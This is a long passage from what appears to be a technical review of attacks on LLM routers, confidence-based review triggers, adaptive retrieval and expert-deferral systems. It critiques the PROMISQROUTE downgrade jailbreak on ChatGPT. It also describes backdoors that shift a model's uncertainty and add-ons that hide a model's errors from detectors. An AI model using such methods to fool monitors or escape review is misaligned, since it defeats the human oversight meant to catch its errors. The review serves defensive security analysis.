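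The two studies seem to disagree about how many harmful prompts go to the weak model before the attack because they set the threshold differently. Zhang and colleagues set it at the median score of the harmful prompts themselves, so they report only 50 percent, whereas Kassem and colleagues kept one default threshold for every kind of query. A real operator calibrates on expected traffic, which is mostly harmless.

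Zhang and colleagues' thresholds show how much this matters. On the matrix factorization router, the median score was 0.10 for harmful prompts, 0.16 for open-ended requests, 0.24 for multiple-choice questions and 0.26 for mathematics. An operator who set the threshold at any of the three higher values would send well over half of the harmful prompts to the weak model, or at least half if many scores were tied. If the share were 96 percent, as in the other study, the formula above would give a success rate of 73.4 percent without an attack, the same rate that the gray-box attack achieved. The experiment shows that an attacker can control this router, but it probably overstates how much harm that control would add in practice.

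On the Llama router, the median for harmful prompts was 0.16, within the range of 0.11 to 0.34 for ordinary questions. That fits the nearly even split that Kassem and colleagues observed.

The study also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock. The router for Anthropic's models sent 10 percent of the harmful requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. The router for Meta's models sent 69.3 percent to Llama 3 70B and the rest to the 8B version. Since 69.3 percent of 50 requests isn't a whole number, the sample may have been different. The study reports no jailbreak success rates for these four models. Claude 3 Haiku may have refused most of the harmful requests it received, in which case sending it 90 percent of them would be no cause for concern.

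## The reported downgrade attack on ChatGPT's GPT-5 router

In an August 2025 blog post, *PROMISQROUTE*, the security company Adversa AI claimed that adding a few ordinary words to a harmful request could make ChatGPT send it to a weaker, less guarded model. The company got ChatGPT to comply with a jailbreak that it had refused without those words, but did not show that a different model had answered.

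### What OpenAI said about the router

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5*, published on August 7, 2025, describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The choice depends on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools and the user's stated intent. For example, a user could type "think hard about this" to get the reasoning model. Once users reached their usage limits, "mini" versions of the models answered instead.

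OpenAI therefore told users from the start that their wording could lead the router to choose a stronger model. Asking ChatGPT for a quick answer could plausibly have had the opposite effect, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Most of the RouteLLM routers, by contrast, treat a plain request for careful handling like any other text.

OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models and the measured correctness of answers, so a phrase that worked one week might fail the next. This makes any attack on it hard to reproduce.

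### The experiments

Adversa AI published its post on August 19. The acronym PROMISQROUTE refers to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker can't reach directly. The company argues that a router has the same flaw because a user's text determines where a request goes.

The post lists several kinds of text that might trigger a downgrade. Some ask for a quick, light answer, name an older model, or ask for a compatibility mode. Others give false statistics about the prompt, such as a low complexity score, or imitate configuration settings that override the choice of model. The company describes experiments only with requests for speed and requests for an older model.

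The main experiment used one complex jailbreak in three ways:

1. In the default mode, ChatGPT refused.
2. After a short opening that asked for a fast and casual exchange, ChatGPT complied almost immediately.
3. With the reasoning model selected by hand, ChatGPT refused after almost a minute.

Adding many words like "quick" and "fast" also worked. The company's earlier tests are less informative. A different jailbreak and an easier question both succeeded without any added text, so there was no refusal to overcome. A request that named GPT-4o also succeeded, but the company admits it cannot guarantee that GPT-4o wrote the answer.

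Shafran and colleagues described attacks on routers, and suggested a similar use for them, seven months before Adversa AI called this a completely novel category of vulnerability.

### Which model answered

The company took the fast reply as proof that a much smaller model had written it. A fast reply suggests that ChatGPT skipped the long reasoning, but the fast model may also have written the original refusal, and the post doesn't report how long that refusal took. If the fast model answered both times, the added words had no effect on the router.

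The post names GPT-4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano as possible destinations, and SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* adds GPT-3.5. The older models are unlikely because OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several others in ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). GPT-4o soon returned, but as a model that users could select themselves. OpenAI describes the mini models as a fallback for people who have reached their usage limits, and its announcement doesn't mention nano. If the added words did change the model, the most likely destination was the ordinary fast version of GPT-5.

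The company could probably have checked which model had answered. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI soon let users choose between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model. Samaa TV dates this change to the week after the launch, before the post appeared. According to The Decoder, users could also hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had answered, but the post doesn't mention this label. Tang and colleagues later had to guess the router's choices from the style of the answers, so the label may not have lasted, or may not have shown what Auto had chosen.

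The post is also inconsistent about how much its authors knew. They write that they reverse-engineered the router's architecture through careful probing, but later they ask how the router works and assume it is a very simple classifier.

### A different model or a different prompt

Words that ask for a casual exchange "without heavy analysis" could make a model more likely to comply with a jailbreak even if the router doesn't switch models. United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*, a summary of tests by two security firms, describes GPT-5 as highly susceptible to jailbreaks that resemble social engineering. The experiment could therefore mean either that the added words moved the jailbreak from the reasoning model to the fast one, or that the fast model answered both times and the words caused it to comply.

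| Test | Expected if the model changed | Expected if the words persuaded the fast model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic routing, jailbreak alone | Refuses | Refuses | Refused |
| Automatic routing, added words | Complies | Complies | Complied |
| Reasoning model | Refuses | Refuses | Refused |
| Fast model, jailbreak alone | Complies | Refuses | Not reported |

Only the last test separates the two explanations, and anyone with access to the Fast mode could have run it in a minute. (The post doesn't make clear whether the test on the reasoning model included the added words.)

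Chance is a third possibility. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so one model can refuse a prompt and then comply with it on the next try. Adversa AI noticed that ChatGPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied, and suspected that several models were responding because the variation was "too high for a deterministic model", but ChatGPT isn't deterministic. If the jailbreak worked one time in three, whatever the wording or the model, three attempts would produce a refusal, a success and a refusal, in that order, 15 percent of the time. The company doesn't report how often it ran each prompt or how many other openings it tried first.

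### Whether the fast model was less safe

Even a proven downgrade would matter only if the fast model gave harmful answers more often than the stronger model. Adversa AI writes that the weak model lacks safety training, but its only evidence is its own jailbreaks. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give separate jailbreak rates for each model.

The two models did differ in at least two areas. OpenAI gave the reasoning model extra safeguards against biological misuse, including always-on classifiers, because it was treating that model as highly capable in biology. A less capable model without those safeguards isn't necessarily more dangerous. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced in its *Model Release Notes* that the fast model "now performs just as well" as the reasoning model in conversations involving mental distress, which implies that it had done worse before. Neither difference measures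 how often jailbreaks worked on the fast model.

An older model isn't always easier to break. In tests that United Nations University summarizes, GPT-4o scored 97 percent for safety with a hardened prompt, and GPT-5 scored 55 percent. If the added words had sent requests to GPT-4o, the attack might have been harder, although ChatGPT doesn't necessarily use the same prompt as those tests.

The Fast mode also weakens the comparison with server-side request forgery, which is serious because it reaches systems that are closed to the attacker. A ChatGPT user could choose the fast model from a menu. If that model was too easy to jailbreak, OpenAI needed to fix the model, and a more robust router would not have helped. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's co-founder, partly agrees. He told SecurityWeek that OpenAI should put a guardrail before the router, make all the models safe, or ideally both.

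The post proposes "cryptographic routing", meaning that the router never uses the user's text to choose a model. That would stop the attack, but it would remove most of the benefit of routing in a general chatbot. The post doesn't explain what cryptography would add.

### Reproduction and response

SecurityWeek repeated the claim and interviewed Polyakov, but reported no test of its own and no comment from OpenAI. No one seems to have published an independent reproduction. OpenAI's model notes for the following year don't mention the attack. The post doesn't say whether the company told OpenAI about the attack before publishing.

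Adversa AI sells AI security services, and the page includes a link to book a demonstration. This gives the company a reason to present an uncertain result as a "fatal flaw", though this is common in security research and doesn't make the finding false. The company also warns that European data could leave the region and that weak models could summarize confidential documents, but the post describes no experiment for either.

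Testing the claim properly would require a record of which model answered each request, the same prompts sent directly to each model with and without the added words, and enough repetitions to rule out luck. A small number of repetitions could be enough. For example, if the jailbreak worked in 2 of 20 attempts without the added words and 12 of 20 with them, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 1,000.

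The record matters because both explanations could be partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fast model complies 30 percent of the time without the added words and 50 percent with them, while the reasoning model complies 5 percent of the time either way. Suppose also that the words raise the fast model's share of requests from 40 to 90 percent. The attacker's success rate rises from 15 to 45.5 percent. The change in routing alone would raise it to 27.5 percent, and the words' effect on the fast model adds the other 18 points. Someone who saw only the answers would probably attribute the whole increase to the router.

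### The savings estimate

The post also claims that OpenAI saves $1.86 billion a year through "secret routing". OpenAI had publicly announced the router and said that the fast model answers most questions.

To get its savings figure, Adversa AI assumed a billion requests a day, averaging 1,500 tokens each. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting, these would cost $6.25 million a day. The company then guessed how requests were divided among five versions of GPT-5, estimated some of the prices, and put the actual cost at $850,000 to $1.2 million a day. However, the division and prices it used give about $583,000 a day, which would make the savings roughly $2.07 billion a year. The company warns readers not to take the estimates as ground truth, but its savings figure appears near the top of the post without that warning, and SecurityWeek repeated the figure.

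The calculation's baseline is a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It measures savings against answering every question at the highest setting, which nobody had done or proposed. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent in four months. Automatic routing therefore probably increased OpenAI's costs for those users.

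### Automatic routing since 2025

OpenAI has since removed the design that the company attacked from its consumer plans. The table combines its announcements with press reports.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | The GPT-5 router launches, and users can soon choose Auto, Fast or Thinking |
| December 11, 2025 | Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, lose automatic switching to reasoning |
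| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retires both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT |
| March 17, 2026 | For paying users, Auto becomes a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking" |
| June 10, 2026 | Plus and Pro users can choose whether Instant switches to Medium, the new name for standard Thinking |
| September 14, 2026 | OpenAI ends automatic switching for Plus and Pro users, except for safety |

None of the published reasons for these changes involves an attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the December change as a way to save money. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users*, the router had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because users preferred a fast answer to a better one.

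ChatGPT still makes some decisions automatically. The September announcement in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mentions only Plus and Pro, so business and university accounts, which had the same setting in March, may still have it. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", which ChatGPT gives when a question needs no personal context and a high-confidence answer is ready. OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures that confidence, and users can turn the feature off.

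Plus and Pro users now choose between the fast model and reasoning themselves, so ChatGPT no longer makes a routine choice that an attacker could influence with a request for speed. OpenAI has also retired the GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, so nobody outside the company can rerun the 2025 experiment there under the original conditions. OpenAI could still check which model answered if it kept records.

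## Attacks that change how confident a model appears

An attacker can change a confidence trigger's decision without changing the model's answer. Triggers usually measure confidence using token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers or the model's stated confidence. Some research systems also use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

### What the attacker must change

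A trigger that reads token probabilities can use the probability of the chosen answer, or it can use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible answers r:

*H = −Σ p(r) ln p(r)*

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) describes a trigger that rejects a prompt as adversarial if the entropy exceeds a threshold. To change the trigger's decision, an attacker has to change the probabilities but can leave the most likely answer the same.

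Token entropy is less useful for longer answers because it also rises when a model could phrase the same answer in several ways, as *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by asking the question several times, grouping answers with the same meaning, and applying the formula above to the groups. If the provider hides the token probabilities, a system can use the share of answers in each group instead, according to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). For example, the semantic entropy is 0.80 if seven of ten answers are "Paris", two are "Lyon" and one is "Nice", and zero if all ten are "Paris". To make the model look certain, an attacker has to make it give the same answer nearly every time.

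Stated confidence is a number that the prompt asks the model to add to its answer, as in "B, 80%". The model writes this number as ordinary text, and the attacker has to change only the number.

### One answer, three levels of confidence

Suppose a model answers a four-option question, and a trigger sends it to a reviewer if the entropy is above 1.0. All the numbers below are invented.

| Probabilities | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Sent to a reviewer? |
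|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 | Yes |
| Made to look certain | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.43 | No |
| Made to look uncertain | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.38 | Yes |

The model answers A every time, so a user sees no difference. If A is wrong, the second row is the dangerous one because the attack has prevented a review that might have caught the error. A smaller change in the probabilities would also work, since 0.66, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.06 have an entropy of 0.98, which is just low enough to avoid review.

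An attacker who wants to waste reviewers' time could aim for the third row. If the model was originally as certain as in the second row, the attack would raise the entropy from 0.43 to 1.38 and send reviewers a question that didn't need review.

For a question like this, the same attack could also change how often repeated answers agree. If the system samples answers according to their probabilities, ten samples would split about 4, 3, 2 and 1 before the attack, and about nine of the ten would be A after it. The two signals are less closely connected in longer answers.

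### The first attacks, on image classifiers

The idea of attacking confidence but not the answer comes from work on images. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made classifiers more confident when they were wrong and less confident when they were right. For each image, their attack follows these steps:

1. Calculate how the model's confidence in its label changes with each pixel.
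2. Shift every pixel by a small amount, to lower the confidence if the label is right and raise it if the label is wrong.
3. If the shift changes the label, halve it and try again, up to 15 times.

In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the target's labels and calculates the shifts using ten of their own ResNet50 models, a common type of image classifier. The table shows the error rate among the answers that a confidence threshold would accept, averaged over all possible thresholds. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all figures are percentages.

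| Target | Accuracy, with or without attack | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, shift up to 0.005 | Error rate, shift up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.2 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 |
| Five ResNet50 models combined | 77.6 | 6.4 | 27.9 | 38.1 |

An operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. It was most effective against ResNet50, the design the attacker used, but it also did serious damage to models of other designs. Averaging the confidence of five models helped somewhat.

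With full access to the target, the attack needed only tiny changes. For EfficientNetB0, changing pixel values by at most 0.005, about one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale, made nearly all of the model's most confident 20 percent of answers wrong.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a classifier with a separate output trained to decide which images to reject. In one white-box test, attacking that output directly raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.67 to 7.72 percent, and attacking the ordinary label probabilities raised it to 8.29 percent. Giving a trigger its own score therefore doesn't protect it if that score depends on the same features as the answer.

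The attacker has to know the right answers, because the attack moves confidence in one direction for right answers and in the other for wrong ones. That makes it hard to use on a large scale. But someone who wants a single false document or loan application accepted only has to raise the model's confidence in accepting it. Galil and El-Yaniv give a loan company as an example. Text is also harder to attack than images, because an attacker can change a pixel by as little as they like but can't partly change one word into another.

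### A backdoor that raises uncertainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, attacked token probabilities in language models by planting a backdoor. They fine-tuned four open models, Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions with six options each. Half the questions contained a trigger. The training minimized

*λ · KL(U ‖ P) + cross-entropy*

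P is the model's probabilities for the options of a triggered question, and U gives every option the same probability. KL divergence measures how far P is from U. In the four-option example above, it is 1.24 for the confident row and 0.002 for the nearly even one, so minimizing it pushes the model toward the nearly even row. The cross-entropy term rewards the model for giving the same answers as before the attack, which keeps the original answer slightly ahead of the others.

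This backdoor requires control of the training process, unlike the router backdoor that Lin and colleagues planted with false labels alone. Once it is planted, anyone who knows the trigger can activate it by adding text. The team tried three triggers: a short inserted phrase, a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and a rewrite of the prompt in Shakespearean English. Users could activate the second by accident because its wording is so ordinary.

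On a fifth set of questions, which the models had not trained on, the inserted phrase succeeded 100 percent of the time for three models and 97.2 percent for Yi-34B. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8 percent for Mistral but was 100 percent for the other three. On biomedical questions, the rate was 57.2 percent for Mistral and remained high for the others.

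These rates are weak evidence of whether the attack would push uncertainty past a trigger's threshold, because any increase in uncertainty counts as a success. A rise in entropy from 0.50 to 0.51 would count but would rarely change a trigger's decision. A phrase that moved entropy up or down at random would also succeed about half the time. Zeng and colleagues also measured how many options the model could not rule out, and report the lower of the two success rates. Mistral's 57.2 percent on biomedical questions is therefore hard to interpret.

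The evidence that the answers stayed the same is also indirect. The researchers compared accuracy with and without the trigger, but accuracy doesn't change if the trigger makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right.

They tested three defenses, all on Mistral:

| Defense | Success rate of the attack afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| More training on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
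| Removing words that raise the prompt's perplexity | 98% |
| Removing the 20 percent of the model's parameters closest to zero | 76.8% |

It makes sense that more training on clean questions had no effect, since those questions don't contain the trigger and so the training doesn't push the model to respond to it differently.

All these experiments raised uncertainty, which would send too many questions to reviewers but wouldn't hide a wrong answer. To hide a wrong answer, an attacker would replace the even distribution U with one that strongly favors a single option. The same training method should work, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this.

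*Chatter Attack* (2026) also raises entropy, but does so to make a reasoning model use more computing time. A model's uncertainty normally falls as it approaches its final answer, and the attack counters this by rewarding more evenly spread token probabilities. As a side effect, the model would probably appear less confident to a system that measured entropy during the reasoning.

### Attacks on stated confidence

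In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) attack models without access to the models' parameters or probabilities. They change the input text, read the confidence figure in the reply, and keep the changes that lower it. Most of their tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on medical questions, questions based on common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

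The first group of attacks changes the user's question. One replaces important words with synonyms, another makes small changes to spelling, and a third randomly replaces, swaps or removes words. The falls below are in percentage points.

| Model | Change to the question | Average fall in confidence | Questions with a fall | Average fall on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 | 29% | 18.5 |
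| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Random word changes | 7.6 | 43% | 17.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random word changes | 4.7 | 33% | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Random word changes | 4.8 | 38% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | Spelling changes | 6.6 | 47% | 11.9 |

Stated confidence didn't change on most questions, but a fall of 17.6 points would take a confidence of 90 percent below a cut-off of 80. The effect also depended on how the prompt asked for confidence. When GPT-3.5 rated each step of its reasoning before giving an overall figure, random word changes lowered its average confidence on yes-or-no questions from 85.5 to 66.9 percent. Changes of any kind barely affected its confidence when it gave only an answer and a confidence figure.

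These attacks often changed the answer too. Random word changes altered 42 percent of the correct answers and 74 percent of the incorrect ones. An operator who compared answers from before and after the attack would notice it much more easily than the one on image classifiers.

The second group of attacks adds a fixed sequence of words to the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before every user's question. To find this sequence, the attacker starts with random words from a list of about 2,000 related to uncertainty, then repeatedly combines the most effective sequences and replaces some of their words. A second version uses GPT-4 to rephrase the best sequences so that they read more naturally.

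| Model | Random words about confidence | Optimized words | More natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 6.7 |

The figures are average falls in percentage points. The largest single fall was 29.5 points, on Llama-3-8B, but neither version worked well on both models. An ordinary user can't edit the system prompt, so the attacker must either have broken into the application or supply prompts to its developers.

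### Raising stated confidence

All of these attacks lower confidence, so they would cause extra reviews. Obadinma and Zhu write that attacks could also raise confidence but would have less room to do so, because models usually state high confidence already. That is true on average, but an attacker who wants to avoid review only needs to raise confidence on answers below the cut-off, where there is room. If the model's stated confidence is 70 percent and the cut-off is 80 percent, the attacker needs to raise it by 10 points.

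Two of the paper's other results suggest that such an increase is possible, because they show that wording alone can change a model's confidence substantially. Adding phrases that asked the models to change how they expressed confidence caused very large shifts. Paraphrasing prompts that contained no attack text raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on the yes-or-no questions by 24.8 points in the simplest format. Neither result shows that an attacker can raise confidence in a chosen wrong answer.

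Defending with paraphrasing or with SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to a prompt to break up attack text, did little to reduce the effect of the attack. Depending on the questions and the format, paraphrasing also changed the stated confidence on 34 to 92 percent of harmless prompts, and SmoothLLM changed it on 72 to 100 percent. A perplexity filter and LLM-Guard, a commercial-style scanner, missed most of the successful attacks in most tests.

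Even without an attacker, stated confidence also hardly changes when the model has too little information to answer. When Obadinma and Zhu removed words from questions in order of importance, average confidence stayed within 15 points of the original even after most of the question was gone. This is a weakness for triggers that use stated confidence, because they are supposed to fire in such cases.

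### Signals inside the model

A small classifier called a probe can estimate from a model's activations whether an answer is likely to be wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that token probabilities did this better than probes in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. But a probe can work before the model has written anything, so a system could start a search without first generating an answer.

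In *CORVUS*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who controls a model can hide its errors from such detectors. They trained small add-ons, amounting to less than 0.5 percent of the model's parameters, on 1,000 general instructions. The training lowered token entropy and changed the patterns of activations and attention (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others). They then fed the same stored answers to the original and altered models and compared the detectors' scores.

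The table shows how often (in percent) each detector ranked an answer with errors as more suspicious than one without, before and after the attack. Guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 53 → 48 | 54 → 50 | 53 → 50 | 53 → 50 |
| Highest token entropy | 57 → 55 | 45 → 47 | 60 → 62 | 61 → 60 |
| Attention | 74 → 48 | 72 → 60 | 69 → 59 | 68 → 47 |
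| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 62 → 45 | 68 → 45 | 68 → 41 | 69 → 46 |

The attack made the attention detector and the probe much less useful. Perplexity was barely better than guessing before the attack, so the attack could not make it much less useful.

The entropy results are the most relevant to triggers. The attack hardly changed how well entropy ranked the answers, but it shifted the scores so far that a fixed threshold stopped working. On Qwen2.5-14B, a threshold set on the original model caught only 9 percent of the answers with errors before the attack and none afterwards. An operator could recover most of that detection rate by recalibrating on the altered model.

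Min and colleagues also report large falls in accuracy, but these are less reliable. On three of the four models, several detectors that no longer caught any errors had an accuracy of exactly 36.3 percent, compared with 50 percent on Llama-2. A detector that flags nothing has an accuracy equal to the share of answers without errors, so the original and altered versions of those three models were probably scored on different mixes of right and wrong answers. This would affect the accuracy figures but not the rankings in the table.

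*H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method, changing the model's activations as it runs so that a probe misclassifies sound answers as invented. An attacker with that much control over the system could often disable the trigger instead.

Changing only the input can also change how confident a model appears, at least for models that accept images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked confidence probes with image changes of at most 8 steps out of 255 that left the answer the same. Training the probes to resist the attack made them more robust but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in all twelve test settings. A probe can't change the activations it reads, so it can resist the attack only by ignoring the features that the attack changes, and those features also carry the useful information.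 The experiment didn't cover retraining the model itself, which might work better.

### Changing the input or altering the model

The answer to who could carry out these attacks depends on the signal.

| Signal | Attacked through the input alone | Attacked by altering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Token or label probabilities | Image classifiers, with the answer unchanged (Galil and El-Yaniv) | Language models (Zeng and colleagues; Min and colleagues) |
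| Agreement among repeated answers | Not established | Only a probe that predicts it (Min and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Language models, often with a changed answer (Obadinma and Zhu) | Not tested in these studies |
| Internal activations | Models that accept images, with the answer unchanged (*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*) | Language models (Min and colleagues; *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models*) |

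Agreement among repeated answers may simply have received less attention. One format that Obadinma and Zhu attacked asks the model several times, but it averages the model's stated confidence instead of measuring how often the answers agree. Repeated sampling makes an attack harder in one respect, because a change to the input has to work in most of the runs. But every run uses the same input, so a false document that reliably leads the model to one wrong answer would also produce near-perfect agreement.

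An attack that alters the model is a risk mainly for operators who download models or add-ons from others. Min and colleagues suggest checking answers with a separate model that the attacker can't modify. This would defeat an add-on that only disguises the first model's signals. It might not stop an attack through the input, because the second model has to read at least some of the same text, and the image attacks worked on classifiers whose internals the attacker had never seen.

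## Attacks on retrieval triggers and on referral to an expert

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Searching takes time and money, and irrelevant documents can mislead the model, so "adaptive" versions use a confidence trigger to search only when the model seems to need the documents. An attacker who prevents the search leaves the model to answer from what it learned in training. A customer might want this from a company's chatbot if the model learned a more generous refund policy than the real one. An attacker can also raise the operator's costs by causing needless searches.

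### Three ways to decide whether to search

Some systems check token probabilities while the model writes and search when one falls below a cut-off. In an invented example, the cut-off is 0.5 and the model drafts "The museum opened in 1974", giving the year a probability of 0.22, so the system searches for the date. If the user's question had mentioned in passing that the museum opened in 1968, the model might have copied that year with a probability of 0.93, and the system would have skipped the search. An attacker could also cause needless searches by asking for rare words or an odd format, which lower token probabilities even when the model would get the facts right.

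Other systems use a separate classifier to rate the question's difficulty before the model writes anything. The classifier works like a router, so an attacker could run the random token search of Shafran and colleagues against it. Adding signs of difficulty, such as mathematical terms, would probably cause needless searches. Making a hard question look easy enough to skip the search would probably be more difficult, as it was on most of the routers Zhang and colleagues tested.

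A model can also request a search by writing a query partway through its reasoning. Such a model follows instructions, so a plain sentence might work as an attack, even though it fails on most routers. Telling the model that someone has already checked the facts could make it skip the search, and telling it to verify every detail could make it search many times.

These attacks are inferred from how the systems work. A brief search found no published experiment that optimized an input to change whether a system retrieves, as distinct from poisoning the documents it retrieves. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) sorts defenses into four stages, all of which come after the system has decided to search: retrieval, reranking, generation and tracing an error back to its source.

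### What ordinary rewording does

The closest experiments on confidence-based retrieval involve no attacker. For *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) had twelve people reword 600 questions to produce two new versions of each. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the rewording changed the decision to search in up to 55 percent of cases. The team tested DRAGIN, which uses token probabilities and attention weights, and Search-o1, in which the model writes its own search queries, but did not test systems with a separate classifier.

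An attacker should be able to manipulate a decision this unstable easily, by trying a few phrasings and keeping one that works. But the 55 percent includes changes in both directions, and skipping a search does no harm if the model already knows the answer. Jang and colleagues also measured how often a system skipped a search it needed, meaning the model got the question wrong without one. This rate reached 9.4 percent when they added spelling errors, though some of those skips might have happened with the original spelling too.

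Rewording also changed the number of searches. When DRAGIN ran on Llama-3.1-8B with questions that require several facts, spelling errors changed the number of searches per question by an average of about 93 percent. For Search-o1 with the same model on simpler questions, the change was only 10 percent. These figures measure the size of the change in either direction, so they don't show that misspelled questions would raise an operator's bill.

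Spelling errors also reduced accuracy. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Search-o1 with a larger model fell from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. This is weak evidence about the decision to search, because rewording can also make the searches worse. For example, a reworded question about the film *Harvest: 3,000 Years* led the model to search for a Korean director and miss the document it needed.

### Requests and invented words that change tool use

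The wording of a request can also affect whether a model calls a retrieval tool, for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a web address and a tool to fetch the page. The models called the tool for 95 to 100 percent of requests to summarize the page, but for 8 to 90 percent of harmful requests about the same page. The researchers then replaced parts of the harmful requests with neutral phrases. Replacing the requested action changed the call rate by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 8 points for replacing the topic.

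The models in this study were probably responding to the harm in the requests, so the result doesn't show that similar changes would affect an uncertainty trigger. It does show that a model may answer without the tool, since Mistral-7B still gave a harmful answer 64.5 percent of the time when it didn't fetch the page.

An unfamiliar word may be enough to cause a needless search. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested AI agents (models that can use tools) on lists of seven items, one of which contained an invented concept. Within each model family, stronger models searched for the concept more often, and more reasoning effort generally increased the rate. A needless search could waste money, and it could also bring planted text into the prompt, because someone who invents a word can publish the only pages about it.

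An attacker who supplies the tool can change its description instead of the user's question. *ToolTweak* (2025) optimizes a tool's name and description so that agents choose it over competing tools. It maximizes the probability of a call to that tool over a set of queries. The same method might therefore produce calls for questions that need no tool, but an attack on the choice between tools doesn't establish that.

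### Learning when to refer a case

A system can also pass a difficult case to a person or a specialist model. With a fixed confidence cut-off, this decision depends only on the main model's confidence, while a method called learning to defer also takes into account which expert is likely to be right. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on this method.

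In their setting, developers first train the main model and the experts, and then train only a "rejector", which assigns each case to one of them. The rejector gives each handler j a score r(x, j) for case x and picks the handler with the highest score. For classification, the main model's cost is 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. An expert's cost follows the same rule, plus a consultation fee. The ideal rejector picks the handler with the lowest cost.

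Training can't minimize this cost directly because the choice jumps from one handler to another. It therefore minimizes a smooth substitute:

*Σ τⱼ · Φ(r, x, j)*

The term Φ(r, x, j) is small when handler j clearly has the highest score, and its weight τⱼ is the total cost of all the other handlers. Suppose the main model is wrong, expert A is right, and expert B is wrong. If an error costs 1 and consulting an expert adds 0.1, the costs are 1 for the model, 0.1 for A and 1.1 for B, so the weights are 1.2, 2.1 and 1.1. Training pushes hardest toward A because A has the largest weight.

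### Sending cases to the wrong expert

The attacker changes the input slightly, to some x′ within a fixed distance of x. In the untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the x′ that maximizes the sum above, so that the case goes to a handler who is likely to get it wrong. In the targeted attack, the attacker picks a handler t and minimizes *τₜ · Φ(r, x′, t)*, which raises that handler's score. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who is paid per case and shares the extra income with the attacker.

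In this setting, the attack affects only the rejector. The model and the experts answer as if they had received the original input, so any loss of accuracy comes from which of them is assigned the input.

The clearest test used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The main model was right 61.0 percent of the time. The three simulated experts were usually right on their own categories and guessed on the rest, so their overall accuracies were 53.9, 45.1 and 5.8 percent. With an ordinary rejector, the whole system reached 72.8 percent, well above the main model or any expert alone.

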